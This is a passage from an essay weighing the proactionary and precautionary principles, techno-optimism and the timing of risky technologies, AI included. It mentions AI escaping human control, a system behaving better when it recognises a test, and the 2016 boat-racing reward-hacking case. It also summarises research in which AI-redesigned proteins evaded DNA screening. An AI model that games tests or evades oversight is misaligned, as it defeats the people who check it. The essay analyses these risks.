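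The complaint about the burden of proof applies to the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle but not to the Rio Declaration, which doesn't assign that burden to anyone. Rio also calls only for cost-effective measures, which answers much of the complaint about harmful regulation. The complaint about worst cases is fair against maximin and any version that treats a bare possibility as evidence. The complaint about neglecting established dangers applies more to how people use the principle than to its wording.

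More distinguishes weak versions of the precautionary principle, which cover only serious or irreversible harm, from strong versions, which cover any harm. He still concludes that all of them are skewed against progress. His most striking argument is that precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. But that argument works best against a version that forbids any new technology until scientists prove that no harm will result, and he gives no source for that version.

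The complaint about the common law matters most for extinction, because a court can award damages only after an injury, and extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive them.

### Trial and error

X-rays illustrate what More calls learning by acting. Early users understood little about radiation, and many suffered burns and cancers. Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally died in 1904 after years of exposure. Others learned from such cases to use shielding and smaller doses, and doctors have relied on X-rays ever since.

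The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already made the general argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He called the demand for proof of safety in advance "trial without error", which a writer in the libertarian magazine Reason reduces to the command "Never do anything for the first time." People discover many dangers only by trying things, so a society that permits only trials it knows to be safe will learn little and leave existing dangers uncorrected. Restrictions may also move a risk instead of removing it, perhaps to people with less experience of handling it.

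Wildavsky wanted many separate people to make small trials one after another instead of enormous gambles, so that they would meet small dangers before large ones. The philosopher Robert Goodin had objected that this is sensible only if people have good reason to expect the errors to be small and can recognise and correct them quickly.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, later turned the argument for trial and error into a default rule called permissionless innovation. Under this rule, people should be free to try out new technologies and business models, and governments should deal with problems as they arise, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. Firms improve their designs and lower their costs by learning from mistakes, and a precautionary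 default deprives them of that chance. The resulting losses are hard to see because they are mainly things that nobody made. Thierer's exception for serious harm could cover extinction, but a critic would still have to make a compelling case before the harm occurred.

### Kelly's and Fuller's versions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *WIRED*, reduced More's ten components to five in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*. They are anticipation, continuous assessment, the ranking of risks (including natural ones), quick compensation for harm, and redirection instead of prohibition. He thinks nobody can declare a technology permanently safe, because users keep altering it and combining it with other inventions. He therefore wants people to try a new technology immediately, keep testing it for as long as it exists, and find a better use for it if it does more harm than good.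 For example, he would stop aircraft from spraying DDT on crops and use it in homes against malaria.

His main argument for testing in real life is that laboratory tests miss indirect effects. The first motorists worried about exploding engines and failing brakes, but traffic jams, smog and long commutes came only when millions of people had cars. No test of a single car could have revealed them. He is right, but the same argument counts against small trials. If the worst effects of a technology appear only when nearly everybody uses it, people will discover them just when it has become hardest to give up. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the same dilemma in 1980.

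The sociologist and philosopher Steve Fuller gives the state a much larger role than More does. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes his proposal for a welfare state that would reward citizens for taking risks and protect them from bad consequences. He wants the state in charge partly because companies care more about profit than about realising human potential. In their 2014 book *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller and Veronika Lipinska make risk-taking a public duty, with compensation for those harmed.

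The people who gain from an experiment are often not the ones who suffer from it, and compensation addresses that unfairness. The sedative thalidomide, which a West German company began selling in 1957, injured about 10,000 babies before its maker withdrew it there in 1961. West Germany later set up a fund for the victims, and many countries tightened their drug laws. The money couldn't undo the injuries, but people were alive to receive it and to write better rules, which wouldn't be true after an extinction.

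### Two principles on one scale

Holbrook and Briggle think the proactionary and precautionary principles, as guides for policy, differ less than their advocates suppose. Max More wrote that people should examine innovations once they appear and remove the harmful ones, but leave the innovators alone. A precautionary regulator would examine innovations before they are introduced. Both principles call for some evidence before acting and some checks afterwards, so Holbrook and Briggle place them on one scale according to how much knowledge they require in advance. Only caricatures of the two principles fall at the extremes of total recklessness and total paralysis.

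They also doubt that either principle can settle a decision by itself. In a dispute over fracking, where drillers force fluid into rock to release oil and gas, the worst outcome for an environmentalist is pollution and for an investor it is a poor return, so both could call their opposing policies precautionary. People may choose a policy for other reasons and then cite a principle to make the choice look impartial.

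Holbrook and Briggle would replace the burden of proof with what they call the burden of risk. Those for and against a project would discuss who should reduce the uncertainty, who would bear which harms, and who would repair them. Kaivanto (2025) likewise argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that weak versions of precaution and of a pro-innovation rule are compatible for AI.

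This is a sensible way to handle fracking, because a government can close a well and make the driller pay for clean water. It works less well for irreversible harm. Two regulators might require the same amount of evidence, but if one plans to gather half of it after release, that half may come too late. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, and nobody would be left to repair the damage.

### Learning from a disaster requires survivors

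The basic objection, which Bostrom made in 2002, is that nobody survives an extinction to learn from it. Instead of trial and error, he called for a "proactive" approach, nearly the opposite of More's, in which people would take decisive action against new kinds of threat before anything had gone wrong.

A civilisation's clean record is also weak evidence that its inventions are safe, and it would learn more from near misses. Suppose it introduces 20 inventions, each with an independent 3% chance of destroying it. It has a 54% chance of surviving them all (0.97²⁰). If the inventions were perfectly safe, a clean record would be certain, so the record is less than twice as likely with safe inventions as with ones this dangerous.

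People can sometimes learn without acting. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead. But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute very little. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A defender of More could say that only the experiment revealed the mistake. But the physicists of 1945 could have made a similar mistake about the atmosphere, and nobody would have survived to discover it. The possibility of such mistakes is a reason for a wide margin of safety when the harm would be irreversible.

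### Releasing a highly capable AI system

Suppose the company in the earlier example has trained its AI system and wants to release it to the public. The system might help cure many diseases, or it might escape human control and kill everyone. The table shows how each of More's components applies to the decision.

| Component | What it implies | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Critics must justify stopping the release | Release |
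| Objectivity | The government publishes its forecasts and appoints a devil's advocate | Neither |
| Comprehensiveness | Officials count the lives that new medicines might save, and also consider delay or a limited release | Depends on the estimates |
| Openness | Everyone on Earth is an affected party | Perhaps delay, since consultation takes time |
| Simplicity | Officials do no more analysis than they need | Neither |
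| Triage | Disease is a proven threat; loss of control is hypothetical | Release |
| Symmetrical treatment | A death caused by AI counts the same as a death from disease | Depends on the estimates |
| Proportionality | The danger must be significantly likely, but nobody could adapt to extinction, so there is no discount | Depends on what "significantly" means |
| Prioritisation | Irreversible harm has priority, but so do immediate and more certain threats | Both |
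| Renew and refresh | Officials review the decision later | Delay, unless the company can withdraw the system |

The sharpest conflict is between triage and prioritisation. Suppose a government can afford either to stop a disease that will certainly kill 100,000 people or to eliminate a 0.1% chance that an AI system kills all eight billion people. Triage favours stopping the disease. Prioritisation favours the measure with the highest expected value, which is the one against AI, because that danger has an expected toll of eight million deaths, 80 times as many. Irreversibility also favours acting against the AI danger, but certainty and immediacy favour stopping the disease.

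The November draft doesn't make clear whether the preference for known threats outranks expected value and irreversibility. Max More put the preference at (d) in a list of priorities and the other two considerations at (e). Known threats take priority if the letters indicate rank; otherwise, decision-makers have to weigh (d) against (e) themselves.

The proportionality component has a similar problem. A probability of 0.1% may not count as significant, in which case officials wouldn't consider a restriction, however many people might die. Max More could fix this by having officials multiply the probability of harm by its severity. But the principle would then be close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the burden of proof would matter only when the estimates were too poor to use.

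In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, applied More's principle to the proposal in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (Goertzel, 2023). He argued that a pause would need a danger as clear as that of a mutated killer virus, and that the letter showed no such danger. He relied partly on a forecast that large language models (systems like the ones behind ChatGPT) would remain poor at invention and at long chains of original reasoning. Later models have gone well beyond those limits. Regulators who wait for clear danger before acting are relying on forecasts like this one to keep people safe.

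### What More says about AI

More also wrote about AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. The futurist David Wood criticised it in a blog post, *The rise of AI* (2023). According to Wood, More cites eight conditions that must all hold for an AI catastrophe, including that the system is deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If each had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all eight would be about 0.4%. Wood replies that AI could cause catastrophe in several separate ways, each of which adds to the total risk. Four independent dangers of 3% each would give about an 11.5% chance of at least one occurring.

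More admitted in a comment under the post that he had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities, and he agreed that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought his list of obstacles mostly suited the scenario in which AI kills everyone. But even there the conditions are probably not independent, because a system that can deceive people and improve itself is more likely to be uncontrollable.

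Like Taleb and colleagues, Wood distinguishes harm from ruin, and he would permit trial and error only where it could not lead to ruin. More denied that he wanted AI's benefits as quickly as possible without safety measures, and said his principle helps people choose a reasonable level of caution and the best institutions to apply it. He would hold the makers and users of AI responsible through existing liability law, product recalls and insurance. He opposes a central AI agency because he expects it to have bad incentives and be influenced by special interests, citing America's nuclear regulator as an example.

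Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent accidents they could afford to pay for. If courts valued each life at $10 million, 100,000 deaths would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion, and a disaster a thousand times as large would cost the company's owners no more. Insurers could demand precautions, but they can also go bankrupt.

More (2006), writing about nanotechnology, also argues against relying on regulators on the grounds that nobody will submit a terrorist device for approval. He is right about terrorists, but a company that openly sells an AI system is much easier to regulate.

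At an online debate in January 2026, More stressed the risk of not using human-level AI. He said that ageing is killing everyone alive and that such AI could help to stop it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Deaths from ageing matter a great deal, but they are not an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because humanity continues as long as people have children.

### Small, reversible steps

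The best proactionary answer to Bostrom is that nobody has to begin with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. If a company releases weak systems before strong ones and can withdraw each one, people will encounter small failures while they can still correct them. OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing less powerful versions first, to avoid having only one chance to get it right. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023), Ronald Bailey, who took part in More's summit, also relied on trial and error when he opposed the proposed pause.

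*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes an economic version of this argument. It shows that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better because the harms come to light sooner. The case is stronger if people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. People would still be alive to study and respond to all of these harms.

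How much a small trial helps depends on whether a dangerous system would reveal itself. Let a be the probability that a new system is dangerous, and m the probability that a dangerous system gives no warning in the trial. Assume that safe systems never cause false alarms. If the trial goes smoothly, the probability that the system is dangerous is

am / (am + 1 − a)

Suppose a is 5%. If m is 20%, a smooth trial lowers the estimated probability of danger to about 1%. If m is 90%, the estimate falls only to about 4.5%, so people learn almost nothing from the trial.

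Several things could make m high for AI. The danger might appear only when millions of copies interact, as traffic jams appeared only with millions of cars. The next version might be so much more capable that we could learn little about it from tests of the last one. A system might also recognise a test and behave better than it would afterwards.

Even an informative trial is of little use if people can't reverse it. A company can switch off a system that runs only on its own computers, provided the system hasn't escaped, but it can't recall one whose files the public has downloaded. If a system is dangerous enough, the trial itself might cause a catastrophe.

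Regulators also have to react quickly. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) points out that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. This supports More's wish for built-in reviews, since a restriction might otherwise outlive its purpose. But gradual release depends on tightening the rules promptly after a bad trial, and when extinction is at stake, tightening them too late would be far worse than relaxing them too late.

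The burden of proof makes a prompt reaction less likely. Suppose a trial produces a strange result that half the experts consider a warning and half consider a harmless fault. Under More's first component, those who want to stop the next release must prove their case, and they may be unable to until a more powerful system is already in use. A government could avoid this by deciding beforehand which results would halt the next release until the company had explained them. The developer would then bear the burden of proof for later, more dangerous releases, as under the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle.

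## Why do techno-optimists expect technology to reduce the danger?

The proactionary principle is a rule for deciding about a technology when nobody knows what it will do. Techno-optimists think they can roughly predict the overall effect of new technology, and they expect it to leave people better off and safer. If they are right, who bears the burden of proof matters much less, because the evidence already favours going ahead.

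### What a techno-optimist has to assume

The philosopher John Danaher has tried to work out what this belief commits people to. In *Techno-Optimism* (Danaher, 2022), he argues that anyone who credits technology with a key role in making good prevail over bad has to defend four premises:

1. *Facts.* The world is, or probably will be, a certain way.
2. *Values.* Certain standards determine whether the good prevails.
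3. *Evaluation.* Given those facts and standards, the good probably prevails.
4. *Technology.* Technology probably plays a key role in bringing this about.

Optimism about the present is easier to defend than optimism about the future, because the facts are already known. In 1800 more than 40% of children died before the age of five, and now fewer than 4% do, largely thanks to vaccines, clean water and better food. An optimist about the future has to forecast the facts, including the chance of extinction, so a person can admire nearly everything technology has done so far and still fear what comes next.

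Danaher considers five critiques of techno-optimism: optimists may have the wrong values, people may get used to each improvement and end up no happier, progress may damage the resources it depends on, belief in progress may be irrational, and technology may be insufficient by itself. He concludes that strong versions of techno-optimism are indefensible but that a modest version, based on human agency, may survive. It holds, roughly, that technology can help the good to prevail if people work to make it do so. This version doesn't justify complacency about existential risk, because the danger falls only if people do that work.

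The word "probably" in the third premise is too weak when extinction is possible. Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of making life wonderful and a 10% chance of killing everyone could accept all four premises but might well still want to stop its development. To defend developing AI, an optimist also has to show that extinction is unlikely enough.

### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Marc Andreessen takes a strong techno-optimist position, arguing that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. Fortune (2023) describes the 5,000-word essay as mainly a political and economic tract defending infinite growth and libertarian capitalism.

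Andreessen expects AI to prevent many deaths, including those from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He therefore believes that slowing AI down will cost lives, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*.

In his manifesto, Andreessen claims that a campaign of demoralisation against technology and life has run for six decades under names that include "existential risk", "Precautionary Principle", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He does not argue that existential risk is small. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) comments that he would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped at the benefits. He also claims wrongly, in a passage that the website AI for Less Suffering reproduces, that the precautionary principle was invented to prevent the large-scale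 use of nuclear power. West German officials developed it to control pollution.

In an essay that June, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen had called it a category error to think that AI might decide to kill people, because a machine is not alive and wants nothing. But a machine can do damage without wanting anything. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 to get a high score in a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, it steered the boat in circles, repeatedly hitting the same high-scoring target while crashing into walls and catching fire. It did this because its designers had mistakenly rewarded it for points rather than for finishing.

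The charge of murder also depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose AI could prevent ten million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if the delay reduced the chance of all eight billion people dying by more than 0.125 percentage points. An optimist may think the reduction would be smaller than that, but has to estimate it before making the charge.

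Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a conversation in which its founders, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), argue that technology can drive growth and abundance.

### The thermodynamic argument

Effective accelerationists have a more ambitious reason for confidence. Their movement began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by a user called Beff Jezos, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Journalists later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the physics behind the movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

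Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more of that energy. They regard life as one result. Evolution then favours whatever replicates best, and intelligence helps living things find resources faster. They regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that helps civilisation grow, because companies and states also compete for resources. They conclude that the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow this "will of the universe" by speeding up the process.

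The last step is the weakest, because even if physics makes some future more likely, that doesn't make it good. A reader commenting under the notes imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because nature wants to recycle her nutrients. Evolution is also poor evidence that adaptation protects any particular species, since more than 99% of all species that have existed are extinct.

Their argument against central control is better. They point out that regulators work with crude models of a complicated society, and that markets try many things at once. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. But selection works on a population in which some members fail and others carry on. Companies can learn from a rival's failed product, but there is only one human civilisation, so no other would carry on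 if it failed.

Jezos and bayeslord also have a different idea of what should survive. They feel no particular loyalty to biological life and think that intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars. They don't worry that such machines might lack consciousness, because they expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones, though they give no evidence for this. A future in which conscious machines replaced humanity might satisfy them, but most people who ask whether AI is safe want to know whether humans will survive it. Such a future might not even count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which concerns intelligent life that began on Earth.

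### Past predictions of doom

A more familiar argument is that many past predictions of disaster were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Instead, food production grew faster than the population. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that five metals of their choice would be cheaper in ten years, after inflation. Simon won the bet, and the price of all five metals had fallen.

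For extinction, this argument has the same weakness as trial and error, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Any generation that looks back will find that every past forecast of human extinction failed, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that experiments can't verify such forecasts, or "at least not more than once". *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes him and describes the same problem in estimates from historical data. Past events that would have prevented anyone from existing today can't appear in the record, however probable they were. Researchers call this gap the anthropic shadow.

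An optimist can fairly reply that most of the famous failed predictions were not about extinction. Many people would have survived the famines Ehrlich predicted. His mistake is still evidence that forecasters of doom underestimate how well people adapt, especially when a shortage raises prices and rewards anyone who finds a substitute.

But some warnings look like false alarms only because people heeded them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that common refrigerants could destroy ozone. Governments later agreed to phase the chemicals out, and the ozone layer is recovering. Past failed predictions are a good reason to doubt forecasts that ignore human ingenuity, but they are very weak evidence about whether a new technology could kill everyone.

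### Pinker and Torres

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He takes nuclear war and climate change seriously but thinks dwelling on a long list of speculative threats is harmful. People who hear that humanity is doomed may conclude that nothing they do matters. Fear can also provoke dangerous precautions. His examples are the American arms build-up after politicians warned of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

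Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the idea of human extinction, replied with a long critique of Pinker's chapter on the subject, accusing him of quoting people out of context and ignoring most of the serious scholarship. For example, Pinker quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell to suggest that ordinary engineering will make AI safe, although Russell has spent years warning that current methods may not make it safe.

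Even if Torres is right about every quotation, Pinker could still be right that gloomy talk makes people give up. That would be a reason to choose words carefully and propose things people can do, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

### Better defence and better attack

Wealth and knowledge have made people safer from many dangers. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and doctors had no vaccine against it and no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed. In 2020 several companies developed effective COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the first known cases. A rich society can also afford sewers, food reserves and buildings that withstand earthquakes.

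The same progress helps people who want to do harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, warn that advances in biology are reducing the money, skill and equipment needed to make dangerous agents. Few groups would want to kill everyone, but some have come close to wanting it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon, but it made nerve gas and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

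In the same newsletter as his speech, Clark describes an experiment by Microsoft and several other organisations that tested both an attack on DNA screening and a defence against it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. The researchers used freely available AI tools to design 76,080 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, though they made none of them. The software reliably recognised the natural proteins but missed some of the redesigned ones. It did better after its makers updated it, but no version caught every variant that looked likely to work.

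As an optimist can point out, the researchers found the weakness before any criminal did, which is a good reason to do such research. But defenders may have to keep improving just to keep the risk from rising. If ten groups could launch a catastrophic attack, each had a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year, and defences let 10% of attacks through, the risk would be about 0.1% a year. If progress then made the defences five times as good, so that only 2% of attacks got through, but also raised the number of capable groups to a thousand, the risk would rise to about 2% a year.

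Different numbers would give a different answer. A single defence can also protect against many attackers at once. For example, a vaccine against a whole family of viruses is useful no matter how many people can make one of those viruses. So the effect of progress on the danger depends on which technologies improve. The programmer Vitalik Buterin accepts this and wants people to favour defensive technologies. Some economists argue that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety.

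### Problems can be solved, but perhaps not in time

The physicist David Deutsch gives techno-optimism a more philosophical basis in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge, and that all evils result from a lack of knowledge. He expects new problems to keep arising but thinks people can solve them.

Even if Deutsch is right about this, people could die before they find the solution. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but the first treatment that reliably kept patients alive came in 1996. Millions had died by then, and there is still no vaccine. HIV was a solvable problem in Deutsch's sense throughout those years. If it had spread as easily as influenza, a treatment in 1996 would have come too late for much of humanity.

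Deutsch's best reply is that nobody can foresee every danger, so the safest civilisation is one that acquires knowledge and wealth quickly. People who slow down to avoid known dangers will have fewer tools when an unexpected one arrives. This is a strong argument against stopping research in general, but a weaker defence of research that creates the danger.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a catastrophe and its remedy could each arrive at any time, with a constant chance per year, after an average of 40 years for the catastrophe and 10 years for the remedy. The chance that the remedy comes first is

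(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/40) = 80%

If faster progress halves both waiting times, to 20 years and 5 years, the chance is still 80%. Faster progress helps only if it shortens the wait for the remedy by a larger proportion than the wait for the danger. It helps a great deal against a danger that doesn't depend on progress, such as an asteroid.

### Natural threats

Techno-optimists are right that humanity can't stay safe forever without technology. Many large species have died out because they could do nothing about a changing climate or an asteroid. How urgently humanity needs such technology depends on how likely a natural catastrophe is to kill everyone soon.

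In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to estimate upper limits on the natural risk of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk had been a constant 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true risk is probably below that rate too. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, and the same reasoning gives the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

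These limits could be too low, because only survivors can do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias with models in which humans must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before anyone can study the past. If the natural risk were very high, any populations that passed the step would usually have done so early and would have a short history, so a history of 200,000 years is still evidence against a very high risk. In the simplest of these models, correcting for the bias less than doubles the limits. The correction is large only if the step takes a very long and almost fixed time, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible.

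Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked the limits against other evidence. Typical extinction rates for mammal species fall within them, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. But the limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. The risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that earlier humans were not, so a natural disaster might do more damage now.

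### How natural and technological risks compare

Published estimates of the risk from technology are much higher. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and the risk from AI whose goals conflict with ours at one in ten. The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a 2022 tournament, reported in the announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The tournament's superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about ordinary events.

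| Estimate | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, almost certain limit | Under about 0.7% a century | 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* |
| Natural extinction, likely limit | Under about 0.012% a century | Two million years of *Homo* |
| Ord, all existential catastrophes | About 17% in a century | One person's judgement |
| Survey of risk experts, 2008 | 19% chance of extinction by 2100 | Opinions |
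| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% chance of extinction by 2100 | Opinions after debate |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% chance of extinction by 2100 | Opinions after debate |

The last four rows cover all causes, but most of the danger they reflect comes from technology. They are much less well founded than the natural limits. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the 66 sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to data or a model. Even when two groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic, their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

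Ord claims only that his figures have the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad from advanced AI, depending on the wording of the question. Skilled forecasters have no obvious advantage in estimating such risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025, so their record doesn't settle which group is right about 2100.

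Still, even the superforecasters' 1% is about a hundred times the likely natural limit for the same period. It is less than twice the almost certain limit, but that limit was deliberately set high. Some evidence also comes from outside surveys. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' almost certain limit on annual natural risk.

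People have also survived nuclear weapons, but only for 81 years, so this record gives optimists little support. By the standard used to set the likely limits on natural risk, it rules out only a yearly risk above about 2.8%, and a risk that high would give civilisation a 6% chance of lasting another century. The record of surviving volcanoes is reassuring because it is so long, but a technology invented last year has almost no record to judge it by.

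This makes natural threats a poor reason to hurry. Imagine a technology that would remove all natural risk of extinction but had a 1% chance of causing extinction when people introduced it. If the natural risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, civilisation would have to last about 8,700 years for the technology to save more than it risked. People can also deal with some natural threats in less dangerous ways. Astronomers have already found about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. (Even this has another use. Sagan and his colleague Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it.)

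The more urgent optimistic argument is that advanced technology would protect people from other technology, such as engineered viruses. This protection could justify taking a large risk, but only if it removed an even larger danger.

### Fast progress and good outcomes

People also use "optimist" for someone who merely expects technology to advance quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses it this way in an October 2025 speech. He defines technology pessimists as people who think artificial general intelligence is impossible, and optimists as people who think it is possible and may come soon. He calls himself a true optimist because he has repeatedly seen new abilities emerge as developers used more computing power.

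The evidence for this kind of optimism is good. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance, and experts 21.4%, to the score that AI systems went on to achieve on a well-known mathematics test. For a test of general knowledge, the figures were 7.2% and 25%.

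But rapid progress is not evidence that the results will be good. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to kill everyone because they expect it to become enormously capable, while a sceptic who thinks AI will soon stall can worry little about extinction. If AI improves faster than expected, its benefits arrive sooner, but researchers have less time to make it safe.

Clark treats the two questions separately. He is optimistic about the pace of AI and about people's ability to make it work for them, but he says that "success isn't certain" and that he is "deeply afraid". He says developers grow these systems more than they design them, and don't fully understand the results. He is an executive of a company that sells AI, so he has a reason to make it sound powerful, but less reason to make it sound frightening. He wants the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, children's safety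 and misaligned systems. Like Danaher's modest optimist, he thinks a good outcome depends on what people do.

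## Does delay raise or lower the total risk?

Delaying a new technology can make it safer, because researchers get more time to find and fix its faults. But delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that the technology might have removed. Philosophers and economists have built models to compare these effects. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, so no model can settle how dangerous AI is. But people can use the models to see which disagreements affect whether delay raises or lowers the total risk.

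### A worked example

Suppose that introducing some technology today would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that every five years of preparation halve that chance. After t years of waiting, the transition risk is

q(t) = 0.2 · 2^(−t/5) = 0.2 · e^(−rt), where r = (ln 2)/5 ≈ 0.139

Until the technology arrives there is also a background risk of b a year, and its arrival ends all later risk. The chance of getting through both dangers is

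S(t) = (1 − q(t)) · e^(−bt)

The delay that maximises S also maximises its logarithm, which is easier to differentiate:

ln S(t) = ln(1 − q(t)) − bt

Since q shrinks at the rate r, the derivative of this expression is

rq/(1 − q) − b

Here rq/(1 − q) is the yearly gain from preparation, and b is the yearly cost of exposure. The gain shrinks as q falls, so waiting is worthwhile only until the gain equals b. Solving rq = b(1 − q) gives the transition risk at which to stop waiting, and from that the best delay:

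q* = b/(r + b)

t* = (1/r) · ln(0.2/q*)

If b is 0.1%, q* is about 0.7% and the best delay is about 24 years. If b is 1%, q* is about 6.7% and the best delay is about 8 years.

The 0.1% value of b is a yearly risk of extinction, so S is humanity's chance of surviving. The 1% value is roughly the share of people now alive who die each year, assuming the technology would have saved them. With that value, S is an average person's chance of living to see the technology and surviving its arrival.

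| Delay | Transition risk | Humanity's chance (b = 0.1%) | An average person's chance (b = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 6.6% | 92.7% | 86.2% |
| 24 years | 0.7% | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| 50 years | 0.02% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the technology and still want launch dates 16 years apart. Small errors in timing matter much less, because any delay from 15 to 40 years gives humanity at least a 96% chance of survival.

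The best delay also varies from person to person. It is zero if b is above about 3.5%. An American aged 80 has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so someone of that age who cared only about their own survival would want the technology immediately, despite the 20% risk.

### How fast does preparation work?

The five-year halving time is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real one. The best length of delay depends heavily on the halving time.

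| Time for preparation to halve the risk | Best delay, b = 0.1% | Best delay, b = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 years | 4 years |
| 5 years | 24 years | 8 years |
| 20 years | 57 years | None |
| 100 years | 67 years | None |
| Never | None | None |

People don't need to wait long if preparation works quickly, but if it works slowly, the wait may be very long or not worth starting. If preparation doesn't work at all, delay only adds background risk, and waiting 24 years would lower humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 78% and an average person's to 63%. This is the strongest argument for going ahead with a risky technology, but it depends on being confident that more research would achieve nothing.

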